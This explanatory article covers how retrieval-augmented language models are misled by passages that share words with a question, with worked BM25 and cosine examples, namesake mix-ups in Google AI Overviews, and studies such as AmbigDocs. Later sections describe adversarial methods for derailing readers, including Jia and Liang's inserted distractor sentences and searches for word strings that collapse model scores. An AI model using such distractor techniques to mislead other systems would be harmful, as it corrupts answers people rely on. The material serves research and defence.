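# How retrieved text that shares words with a question misleads language models

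## How a language model answers from retrieved text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions from a collection of documents. A program searches the collection and gives a few passages, with the question, to a large language model, which writes the answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Power of Noise* that the method suits company files and other material that changes too often for a model to have learned it in training. A characteristic failure of RAG is that the model sometimes builds its answer from a passage that repeats the question's words but answers a different question. The wrong answer then looks as well sourced as a right one.

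A retriever picks passages for the question, a reranker reorders the best ones, and a reader, the language model itself, writes the answer. Some systems leave out the reranker. The question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" shows what each component does.

### Cutting documents into passages

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into short passages. Cuconasu and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words. OpenAI's file search tool for developers cuts documents into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and neighbouring chunks share 400 tokens by default.

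Anthropic warns in a guide for developers that when a document is split into chunks, a single chunk may lack the context needed to make sense of it. For example, a biography gives its subject's full name early on and then uses "he" or "the president" for pages, so a passage that gives a date may well lack the name.

Suppose that the collection holds these two passages:

- The Robert passage: "Robert Todd Lincoln, eldest son of Abraham Lincoln, was born on 1 August 1843."
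- The Kentucky passage: "The sixteenth president of the United States came into the world in Kentucky on 12 February 1809."

The Robert passage is slightly reworded from *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), which uses it as an example of text on a closely related topic that lacks the answer. The Kentucky passage is invented, but it gives the right date.

### Ranking by shared words

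The simplest way to rank passages is by keyword overlap, the share of the question's content words that also occur in the passage. The Lincoln question has three content words: "Abraham", "Lincoln" and "born". All three occur in the Robert passage and none in the Kentucky passage. A retriever that ranks by overlap therefore puts the passage with 1843 at the top and the passage with 1809 at the bottom.

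Working search engines use a more careful count. The standard one is a scoring formula called BM25, which *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) derives and explains. For each question word that occurs in a passage, BM25 adds the product of two factors to the passage's score.

One factor gives rarer words more weight. If the collection has N passages and n of them contain the word, the factor is log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). In a made-up collection of a million passages, with "born" in 100,000 of them, "Lincoln" in 5,000 and "Abraham" in 2,000, the three words get weights of 2.2, 5.3 and 6.2, using natural logarithms. Words like "when" and "was" occur in nearly every passage and do little to distinguish one from another, so the sum below leaves them out.

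The other factor rewards repetition, but less and less. For a word that occurs tf times in a passage of average length it is tf / (tf + k₁), where k₁ is a constant that usually lies between 1.2 and 2. With k₁ at 1.5, one occurrence gives 0.40, two give 0.57, three give 0.67 and ten give 0.87. However often the word comes back, the factor never reaches 1. For passages of other lengths the formula multiplies k₁ by (1 − b + b × length / average length), with b usually between 0.5 and 0.8, so that a long passage needs more occurrences to earn the same credit. Treating both Lincoln passages as of average length gives these scores:

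| Question word | Rarity weight | Times in Robert passage | Score | Times in Kentucky passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham | 6.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lincoln | 5.3 | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| born | 2.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6.4 | | 0 |

BM25 does no better here than the plain count, and in one respect it does worse. It adds 0.9 to the Robert passage's score for the second "Lincoln", which is there because the son shares his father's surname. A person would take "Robert Todd Lincoln" as a sign that the sentence is about somebody else.

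The theory behind BM25 explains why. Robertson and Zaragoza treat the number of times a word occurs as evidence of a hidden property they call eliteness, a form of "aboutness" that means the passage is about the thing the word denotes. Credit for repetition levels off because repeating a word can show, at most, that the passage is about that thing. The Robert passage is about Abraham Lincoln, in part, and about a birth, but it isn't about Abraham Lincoln's birth. BM25 can't represent that distinction because it adds up scores for separate words. It also ignores word order. Robertson and Zaragoza defend this by arguing that for many queries a person could still judge a document's relevance if its words were scrambled. That seems fair for many searches, but not for the Lincoln question, because a person reading a scrambled version of the Robert passage couldn't tell which of the two men was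 born in 1843.

### Ranking by embeddings

The other common method compares meanings, or tries to. A neural network called an encoder turns the question into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and does the same for every passage. The retriever treats each list as a vector, an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and looks for passages whose arrows point the same way as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

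cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine of two vectors, cos(u, v), is u · v / (|u| |v|), where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / 25, or 0.96. Vectors in the same direction have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0. If the encoder scales every vector to length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the nearest passage is also the one with the highest cosine. Some systems, including the one Cuconasu and colleagues used, take the dot product u · v without dividing by the lengths.

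Embedding search can retrieve the Kentucky passage when BM25 cannot, because an encoder trained on enough text can place "came into the world" close to "born", and "sixteenth president" close to "Abraham Lincoln". But the cosine still only measures how alike two texts are. The encoder computes the passage's vector without the question, so a single vector has to represent everything in the passage, and no step checks whether the date belongs to the father or to the son.

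Shared words also still affect how models judge whether sentences have similar meanings. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a third sentence that kept most of its words but changed its meaning. A model passed if it placed the sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the third. Two recent embedding models were almost perfect when the third sentence swapped one name for another, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. The Robert passage is closer to the harder case, because it contains Abraham Lincoln's full name and differs from the question in who was born.

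Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested this more directly in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*. One of their questions was which country Mukul Roy is a citizen of, and they compared how retrievers scored the sentences "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" and "Mukul Roy died in India". Only the first is about citizenship, though it is false. Across 1,000 cases of this kind, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest of the eight retrievers tested, scored the sentence about the wrong relation higher 65.0% of the time; the lowest rate among the eight was 36.6%. These rates overstate how often users would encounter the problem, because the sentences come from templates and the researchers kept only cases in which the underlying model already gave the familiar answer (here India) the higher probability. They attribute the result to the retriever partly searching for the answer that its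 underlying model rates as likely. That would help with the Lincoln example, because 1809 is a well-known date, but not with a question about a firm's own staff.

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) gave retrieval models a harder test. One question was who publishes the video game Assassin's Creed Unity. A short decoy repeated the game's name and added that it had received mixed reviews. The other passage named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, eight retrieval models scored the passage with the answer higher in between 0.4% and 8.0% of cases. Much of this effect comes from surrounding the answer with unrelated text. When the researchers opened both passages with a sentence about the right subject and put the answer in only one of them, the better-trained retrievers scored the passage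 with the answer higher on average. Including the answer can therefore raise a passage's score, but a repeated name and a short text can easily raise it more.

Many commercial systems run both kinds of search. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes how developers can weight keyword matches against embedding matches when the service merges the two rankings. Merging helps when one method misses a passage that the other finds. It does much less to keep out a passage like the Robert one, which has the right words and is on nearly the right topic.

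### Reranking and reading

A reranker can compare a question and a passage more closely than the retriever can because it processes them together. This takes too long for millions of passages, so the system reranks only the retriever's top few; Amiraz and colleagues used the top 20. In principle, the reranker should be able to distinguish the son from the father.

How much rerankers improve on BM25 depends on the material. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, tested six rerankers against plain BM25. On questions that people had typed into Google, with passages from Wikipedia, the best reranker put a gold passage (one that contains the correct answer) first 85% of the time, compared with 46% for BM25. On fact-checking claims with evidence from the open web, the rerankers scored between 65% and 73%, and BM25 scored 66%. To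 trace the errors, Hagström and colleagues took the BM25 score of the best gold passage and subtracted that of the best passage without the answer. The rerankers tended to fail where this difference was markedly low. For the two Lincoln passages it is 0 − 6.4, which is very low for such a small example. A better prompt raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 73% to 83% on the fact-checking claims.

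The system then pastes the surviving passages into a prompt, along with the question and an instruction. OpenAI's file search tool passes on at most 20 chunks by default. Cuconasu and colleagues instructed their reader models to extract an answer of no more than five tokens from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none of the documents contained one. The reader writes its reply one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the question, the passages and the tokens it has already written. This procedure does not guarantee that the reader will match a date to the right person. Even when given a gold passage, the reader can still answer wrongly. In one example from Cuconasu and colleagues, the question was who owned the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. According to the passage, Han Solo had won it from Lando Calrissian, but the reader answered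 "Han Solo".

### Kinds of passage

The Kentucky passage is a gold passage for the Lincoln question, even though the two share no content words. Cuconasu and colleagues use "gold" more narrowly, for the one passage that their dataset pairs with the question, and call any other passage that contains the answer "relevant".

The Robert passage is a hard distractor, meaning that it resembles the question in topic and wording but does not answer it. Many papers call such a passage a hard negative or a distracting passage. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse and a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. Amiraz and colleagues use "hard" differently, for a passage that has a probability above 0.8 of leading the model answering the question to give an answer when it should decline. By that measure, passages like the Robert one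 were on average the least misleading of the four kinds that they had a language model write, despite their close resemblance to the question.

A random passage is one chosen without regard to the question. For a question about Lincoln, it might be a paragraph about car airbag patents.

A reader abstains when it replies that the passages do not contain the answer. Suppose the retriever delivers the Robert passage and the airbag paragraph but misses the Kentucky passage. Amiraz and colleagues instruct the reader to write "NO-RESPONSE" in such a case rather than use its own knowledge, so abstention is the correct reply. Answering "1843" would be the failure described at the start, while "1809" would be true but would break the instruction, since the date could only have come from the reader's training. Lincoln is an easy case because his birthday appears in countless texts, so the reader can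 compare a wrong date in a passage with what it learned in training. If the question were when a certain employee joined a certain firm, the reader would probably have learned no date to compare.

Researchers explain an answer like "1843" in three ways. Some attribute it to the language model, which gives extra probability to words it has just read. Others attribute it to the retriever, which supplies the passages most likely to mislead the model. A third group attributes much of the measured harm to how researchers write their tests and instructions. These explanations differ on whether the harm comes from the added text's resemblance to the question or from its length, whether stronger models avoid it, and where in the system engineers can fix it.

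## Answers that mix up people, firms or topics with the same name

The Lincoln example is artificial, but similar mistakes have reached many people. Many documented cases come from Google's AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes from web pages and that Google shows above its ordinary search results. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, puts their audience at more than 2.5 billion people a month. Several of the mistakes mix up people, firms, places or works that share a name. Outsiders cannot see which passages Google's model received, so explanations of the mistakes come from a court, the people affected or reporters, and their reliability varies.

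### The Ontario bakery

In July 2026, customers of Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, began asking staff whether it was closing. The owner, Amanda Herrfort, told CTV News that on 18 July she received a screenshot of an AI-written Google result that gave 31 July as the closing date. The business had no plans to close, but a bakery in Illinois, also named Anna Mae's, had just announced that it was closing. According to PPC Land, which cites a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the false answer appeared in a search for "Anna Mae's Bakery". Herrfort typed a correction into Google's AI search bar and received a reply promising a fix. The results now appear to be correct.

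Both outlets trace the error to the Illinois closure, and they are very probably correct, though Google did not confirm it. A spokesperson said only that problems can arise when the web lacks good information on a topic. That may be part of the explanation, because a business that is staying open rarely announces it, and the Illinois notice may have been the only recent news about any Anna Mae's. But the overview also placed the closure in Millbank, which an Illinois bakery had no reason to mention, so the model seems to have taken the place from one source and the news from another.

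### The Munich publishers

A much better documented German case concerns the Munich publishing house behind the name Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026 someone searched for "Verlagshaus24" together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Two overviews, six days apart, began by answering yes. Together they described subscription traps, unexpected bills for services after phone calls that never took place, frequent name changes, and paid content that stayed locked. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, but a search on 10 February still returned a broadly similar text.

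On 28 May a regional court, LG München I (2026), issued a preliminary injunction against Google. The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms in the overviews or contained the accusation that the publishers often changed their name. It also found that the source Google listed first, a law firm's warning about another company, did not mention the publishers. The judges nevertheless found that the claim about telephone calls was recognisably based on that article. The claim included bills for "company listings" and "Premium Gold packages", which are unusual products for a publisher of books and magazines.

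The ruling is provisional and narrower than some headlines suggested. The judges treated the supposed link to the other firms as false because the publishers supplied a sworn statement and Google did not specifically rebut it. Google also cited bad customer reviews, but the judges found that the customers were complaining about service and orders, not about being lured into subscriptions. They refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because it isn't damaging in itself and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

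The published judgment omits the other firms' names, so it is also unclear whether they were namesakes. The pages may have matched the query by topic instead. A search for a firm's name and "scam" tends to return pages about scams by any firm, because few pages are written about a firm being honest. If so, the retriever found pages that matched "scam" but not the firm's name, and the model reading them attributed the scams to that firm.

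Google said that it disagreed with the Munich ruling and planned to appeal, and that the case concerned specific, narrow errors, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Other German courts have disagreed about who is responsible for such text. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that are in line with Munich's. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined in a trademark case to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own statements, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) by the law firm Grünecker.

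### Cases that rest on allegation or inference

Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, says he learned in December 2025 that a Google AI Overview described him as a convicted sex offender on the national register. He heard of it from the Sipekne'katik First Nation, which cancelled one of his concerts and later apologised publicly. He sued for at least $1.5 million in February 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. MacIsaac claims that Google's system confused him with another person with the same surname, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. Google had said in December that it uses cases in which overviews misinterpret web content to improve its systems. No court will test MacIsaac's explanation in this suit, because he filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July, according to Powless's *Nova Scotia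 musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). The Canadian Press also reported the end of the case in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

Ed Hope, a British doctor, has a YouTube channel, "Dr. Hope's Sick Notes", where he comments on medical scenes from films and television. (In Britain a sick note is a doctor's certificate that a patient is unfit for work.) Search Engine Land's *Doctor* reproduces the overview that came up for the query "what happened to dr. ed hope sick notes". According to the overview, the medical council had suspended Hope in June 2025 for running a company that sold sick notes. Hope says that in ten years of practice he has never faced a complaint, let alone a suspension. He suspects that the system combined the name of his channel, his months of silence on YouTube and a real scandal about sick notes that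 involved another doctor. This is only his inference, but it fits the overview, which mixes correct details about his channel with the false story. The two doctors share a profession and a link to the phrase "sick notes", but not a name. A later search returned a vague answer about an online creator and some "drama".

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges in a lawsuit that a Google AI overview wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing it. According to TechHelp, the attorney general had sued other solar companies. One of the four sources Google cited was a newspaper article that mentioned Wolf River, but not as a defendant. The company says one customer cancelled a $150,000 project after seeing the claim.

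The other plaintiff is James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that overviews described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for the murder of three women, and cited Wikipedia. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October. In the series, Keene tries to get a confession from a fellow prisoner suspected of several murders, so the overviews may have attributed that man's sentence to Keene. If this guess is right, the error resembles the one with the Robert passage, where the text mentions two people and the reader takes a fact about the wrong one.

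These cases suggest that an identical name is only the strongest of several kinds of overlap that can lead to a mix-up. The two bakeries have the same name. MacIsaac, if his claim was right, shared only a surname with the offender, and Hope shared a phrase with the other doctor. Wolf River was in the same line of business as the companies that the attorney general had sued and appeared in the same newspaper article.

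### How often such errors occur

There is no good figure for mix-ups of this kind. The most prominent measurement of Google's AI Overviews, which the AI start-up Oumi made for *The New York Times*, covers errors of every sort. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz) reports that Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions OpenAI published to test language models. Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The newspaper combined the error rate with Google's five trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The arithmetic is correct (9% of five trillion, spread over a year, is about 51 million an hour), but it wrongly assumes that every search produces an overview.

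Google objected that the study used one AI model to grade another, that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, and that its questions do not resemble what people search for. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the last point was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluations are crucial. Of the three objections, this one matters most for namesakes. OpenAI admitted a question to SimpleQA only if it had a single indisputable answer and one of two older models had answered it wrongly. The first condition tends to exclude questions about a name that several people share, and the second makes the questions harder than usual. The 9% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often overviews confuse namesakes.

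TechHelp summarises another study, a May 2026 preprint that compared 98,020 claims from AI Overviews with the pages they cited. The pages did not support 11% of the claims. Some (4.1% of all claims) conflicted with the cited text, and the rest (about 7%) matched nothing in the text that the researchers could retrieve. Such a check would catch the Munich error, because the law firm's article did not mention the publishers, but it could easily miss the bakery error. If the cited page is headed "Anna Mae's" and announces a closure, the claim looks well supported unless the person or program checking it notices the address.

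### A controlled test with namesakes

Public cases show that the error happens, but not what text the model was given. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) controlled that text by giving models a question about a shared name along with passages about several people or things with that name.

The researchers started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that a name could refer to. They cut the articles into 100-word passages and looked for pairs, from different articles under the same name, that shared a run of four to nine words, because shorter runs suggested unrelated topics and longer ones suggested near copies. GPT-4 wrote the first batch of questions, each of which the two passages in a pair answer differently. A smaller model, trained on the questions that passed a set of filters, wrote the rest. A model then searched the remaining articles under each name for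 further answers. The dataset has 36,098 questions covering 102,624 entities, with an average of 2.9 answers per question. In a sample of 100, 4% had a wrong generated answer and another 2% had a passage that discussed several of the namesakes.

Each passage in this collection is a gold passage for one namesake and a hard distractor for the others, because it resembles their passages in wording and topic.

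One of the questions is "In which state was Judge Day born?" Three American judges fit: Charles Bernard Day, born in Alabama; Edward William Day, born in Rhode Island; and William Louis Day, born in Ohio. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that sorts replies into five types by counting. In the table, *m* is the number of namesakes in the passages, *p* is the number whose answer the reply gives with their full name, and *u* is the number whose answer it gives without any word that would identify them.

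| Type of answer | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | p = m | Each of the three judges by full name, with his state |
| Partial | p at least 1 but below m, u = 0 | William Louis Day was born in Ohio, and Charles Bernard Day in Alabama |
| Ambiguous | p = 0, u = 1 | Judge Day was born in Ohio |
| Merged | Any other combination | Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio |
| No answer | p = 0, u = 0 | The passages do not contain the information |

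The program's judgments agreed well with a human evaluator's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Lee and colleagues regard the merged answer as the worst of the five because it can mislead. An ambiguous answer is true of at least one person, but a merged answer may be true of nobody, such as one that says a judge was born in three states.

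They tested five models with nothing but gold passages, at most five per question. The percentages follow from the results that they report:

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27 | 32 | 15 | 21 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 42 | 4 | 19 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 | 34 | 23 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7 | 47 | 19 | 20 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 39 | 25 | 12 | 21 | 3 |

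All of these models are old, so their scores don't show how often a model from late 2026 would mix up namesakes. Two patterns in the scores are still instructive.

The share of complete answers varied widely across models, from 7% to 39%, while the share of merged answers hardly varied. GPT-4 gave the most complete answers but still merged about as often as Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. For example, when asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate, Llama 2 7B replied that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Joseph Grundy served in the first period, and Felix Grundy served in the second, a century earlier. The model copied both sets of dates correctly but attributed them to one man.

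Second, examples helped models list every namesake more than they stopped models from merging them. When the researchers put two model answers into the prompt, each naming every namesake, GPT-4's complete answers rose from 39% to 59% and its merged answers fell from 21% to 13%. Mistral 7B's complete answers rose from 33% to 44%, but it merged as often as before. Llama 2 7B gave fewer complete answers than it had without the examples. The original instruction told the models to answer from the context but did not ask for every possible answer, so many of the partial answers are a fair response to it, though no reading of it calls for merged answers.

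Lee and colleagues also tested models with one passage and with several, to separate difficulty reading a passage from difficulty keeping namesakes apart. For each namesake, they multiplied the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply by the share of the identifying name's words that appeared, then averaged the products. The models scored between 0.23 and 0.47 with several passages and between 0.76 and 0.84 with a single passage containing the answer, so they could usually find the answer when there was only one person to read about. But the gap exaggerates the confusion, because a reply that correctly covers one of three namesakes and ignores the others scores only 0.33, and because the researchers also accepted the shared name as identification in the single-passage test.

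The AmbigDocs program has no category for the error that caused the harm in Millbank, where the answer named one business and gave it the other's news. It counts the false sentence "Charles Bernard Day was born in Ohio" as "ambiguous", because the sentence contains William Louis Day's answer without his name. It would even count an answer that fully swapped two namesakes' facts as "complete". Lee and colleagues found no such swaps in the 600 outputs they read, probably in large part because they put the title of the Wikipedia article, which includes the full name, before every passage. A commercial system may drop the title when it splits a document into passages, and then nothing in the passage shows which Judge Day it concerns.

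Their passages were also unusually complete. When they used an ordinary embedding retriever to search Wikipedia with the ambiguous question, the five passages returned included only 1.2 gold passages on average, although there were almost three namesakes per question. A model that sees a passage about only one namesake has no contrasting passage to show that others exist. Google's model was in that position if the Illinois announcement was the only passage about a closure that it received.

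### What the models register internally

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, found that language models can tell namesakes apart. They examined the lists of numbers that a model computes for each word, and tested whether mentions of the same entity lay close together and mentions of different entities lay apart. On their scale, where 1 means perfect separation, Llama 2 7B scored 0.38 before its first layer and 0.87 after its eighth for names that could refer to more than one thing. Mentions of "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the American state were mixed together before the first layer, but by the eighth the model had used the surrounding words to separate them. The best layers of the five models they tested scored between 0.8 and 0.9.

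Three of the five models, Llama 2 in two sizes and Mistral 7B, are close relatives of models that merged about a fifth of their answers in AmbigDocs. Both results can hold, because a model may represent two senators as different people and still not use that distinction in its reply. Sakata and colleagues found the clearest separation in early layers, about a fifth of the way through the model. For entities with several names, it weakened in later layers, and they suggest that predicting the next word may interfere. The evidence is weaker than it may look, because they reduced the numbers to the 20 dimensions that best separate known entities and used only entities that occurred at least five times in their data. Finding the distinction inside a model also does not show that the model uses it, and two obscure people with the same name would be harder to separate than two Georgias.

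### True sentences in a false biography

A careful reader will find a short merged answer about a birthplace odd, but the same error is harder to see in longer texts. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had models write biographies from documents about several people with the same name. They found that models wrote paragraphs that combined true sentences about different people as if they all described one person.

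A paragraph that mixes up people with the same name can pass a common fact check. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into single claims, checks each against a reference source and reports the share that the source supports. This assumes that a text made up of true claims is true. For example, a biography might say, "Senator Grundy entered the Senate in 1829. He left it in 1930." Each sentence is true of a different Senator Grundy. A check that accepts a match with either man gives the text 100%, while one that first settles which man the text is about can give at most 50%. The error is in the word "he", which wrongly implies that both sentences are about the same man but isn't a separate claim that can be looked up. Chiang and Lee therefore proposed a version of the score that accounts for which person each claim describes.

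Citations don't protect users from this error either. A biography that combines different people can link each sentence to a page that supports it. A user who follows all the links will find every statement confirmed, unless the pages make it obvious that they concern different people. The overview about Hope is somewhat similar, if his explanation is right. He is a doctor, he is known online and his channel is named "Sick Notes", so a user who checked those details first would have found them correct and might well have trusted the rest.

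### Is the question to blame?

One could blame the question, since nobody can say in which state "Judge Day" was born without knowing which judge is meant. A person given the question without context might well pick the wrong judge. AmbigDocs has no human score for comparison because Lee and colleagues did not ask people to answer their questions.

The objection is reasonable for some of the five types. An ambiguous answer gives the user one reasonable reading, and it may be the most useful reply if nearly everyone who uses the name means the same person. A partial answer is at worst incomplete. Readers who see a low share of complete answers may count both types as failures, which makes the models look worse than they were.

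An ambiguous question is a reason to choose one reading or to present the readings separately, but it does not justify combining them. A person given three files, each headed with a different full name, would not report that one judge was born in three states. The models in AmbigDocs also had the full names in their input, so they could have put the matching name next to each state by adding a few words.

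Ambiguous queries don't explain the public cases well either. Hope's query contained his name and his channel's name, and the query about Verlagshaus24 named the firm. The search for "Anna Mae's Bakery" was ambiguous, and an answer labelled as being about the Illinois shop would have been reasonable. But the overview named Millbank, so it made a false claim about the Millbank business, whichever one the user meant.

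### When to list, pick or ask

Lee and colleagues treat the complete answer as the ideal, which it usually is for short facts. Half of their questions had two answers and another quarter had three, so one or two sentences would cover most of them. For example, a good reply to their question "When is ACL 2024?" gives both the August dates of the Association for Computational Linguistics conference and the October dates of the Austin City Limits music festival. Listing works less well when dozens of people or things share a name, or when the user wants a long answer about one of them. The researchers left out names with more than ten meanings, so their counts understate how long a list can get for a common personal name.

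If one namesake is far better known, the system can pick that one, as long as the answer includes a detail that lets the user spot a mistake. A customer in Ontario who read "Anna Mae's in Illinois is closing" would have known at once that the news was about a different Anna Mae's. Without "in Illinois", the same answer could start a false rumour that the Ontario one is closing.

The system can instead ask which one the user means, an approach that several research groups have studied. Asking takes the user some time, so it isn't always worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the user means the likeliest namesake, *C* the harm of answering about the wrong one, and *q* the nuisance of a question. Answering about the likeliest namesake without asking causes an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*, so asking is better when that exceeds *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.95 and *q* is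 1 unit. If giving the wrong opening hours does 5 units of harm, the average harm is 0.25 and the system should answer. If wrongly attributing a criminal record does 1,000 units, the average harm is 50 and the system should ask. The same degree of doubt can therefore justify an answer about a shop's hours but not one about a conviction.

That comparison covers cases where it is unclear whom the user means. In most of the public cases, it was unclear whether a retrieved report about an offender, a scandal or a lawsuit was about the person in the query. The user can't settle that, so asking doesn't help. The system has to find a detail in the passage, besides the shared words, that ties it to the right person, such as a place, an employer or a date of birth. If it finds none, it has to leave the claim out. The judges in Munich thought such a check was feasible, noting that Google could compare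 an overview with its source pages without contacting the people who wrote them.

When the passages identify two parties that are easy to confuse, the answer can also point this out. By the time of the judgment, Google's overview for the same Verlagshaus24 search included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm that came up in similar contexts.

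## First view: the reader favours words it has just seen

One explanation of these mistakes is that the reader, the language model itself, tends to build its answer from text that shares words with the question, or from words that have just appeared in its prompt, whether or not that text answers the question. If so, a better retriever would hide the weakness without fixing it, because any stray sentence on the right subject could still trigger it. The earliest evidence comes from tests that predate today's chatbots.

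### Reading tests with one sentence added

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. At the end of each paragraph, they added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. Given the original paragraph, a leading model correctly answered "John Elway". After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

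A program drafted the added sentences. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced "ABC" with the similar name "NBC" and "domestic" with its opposite, "foreign". It then took a false answer of the right grammatical type from a fixed list and combined it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

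Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match. In a severe version of the test, the researchers tried up to five added sentences on each model and kept the most damaging one. The average score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With one sentence picked at random, the models' average was 46.6, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. When the four models that the researchers studied most closely went from right to wrong in the severe version, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

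Another experiment isolates the effect of shared words. Jia and Liang used a program to search for the ten-word strings, grammatical or not, that most reduced models' scores. When the program could use only common English words, the average score of the four models fell from about 76 to 46.1. When it could also use words from the question, the average fell to 6.7. The searches differed only in access to the question's words, so those words account for the further drop of about 39 points. Because the program queried each model many times to find its worst strings, the scores don't measure the effect of ordinary text.

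Retraining helped less than it first seemed to. One model scored 34.8 on the severe test and 70.4 after training on similar added sentences. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few familiar false answers.

### The word-overlap heuristic

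McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a similar tendency in a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models used a shortcut, the word-overlap heuristic, and accepted any second sentence whose words all occurred in the first. This shortcut correctly accepts "The banker saw the actor" after "The banker near the judge saw the actor", but it also wrongly accepts "The lawyer called the judge" after "The judge called the lawyer".

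To find out, they generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The pairs covered the general shortcut and two narrower forms of it, in which the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first or a complete clause of it. They tested four models that had done well on the standard test for the task. The models were almost always right where the shortcut works. Where it fails, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT, then among the best language models, scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and the object, like the judge and the lawyer.

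Models may have learned the word-overlap heuristic because the training data mostly supported it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that supported the heuristic and 261 that contradicted it, so a model that relied on it would have been right about nine times out of ten on those pairs. In 133 of the exceptions, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, and a model could handle those with another shortcut, by treating any such pair as a contradiction. BERT was probably capable of doing better, since other research had shown that it could distinguish subjects from objects. Adding training examples in which the word-overlap heuristic fails also made the problem less severe.

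Jia and Liang tested earlier models that could only mark a phrase in a paragraph, and McCoy and colleagues tested ones that could only choose a label. Each model had learned one task from one collection of examples, whereas a current reader writes free text after training on a vast range of material. The old scores are therefore little evidence of how often a current reader fails. The cause of the failures may still apply, because training rewards any shortcut that is usually right.

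### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Llama See, Llama Do* that text-generating language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even one unrelated to the question. They named this effect contextual entrainment.

Before it writes a token, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

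P(t) = e^logit(t) / (sum of e^logit over all tokens)

Entrainment is the change in a word's logit when the prompt includes some extra text, the context:

Δ(t) = logit of t with the context − logit of t without it

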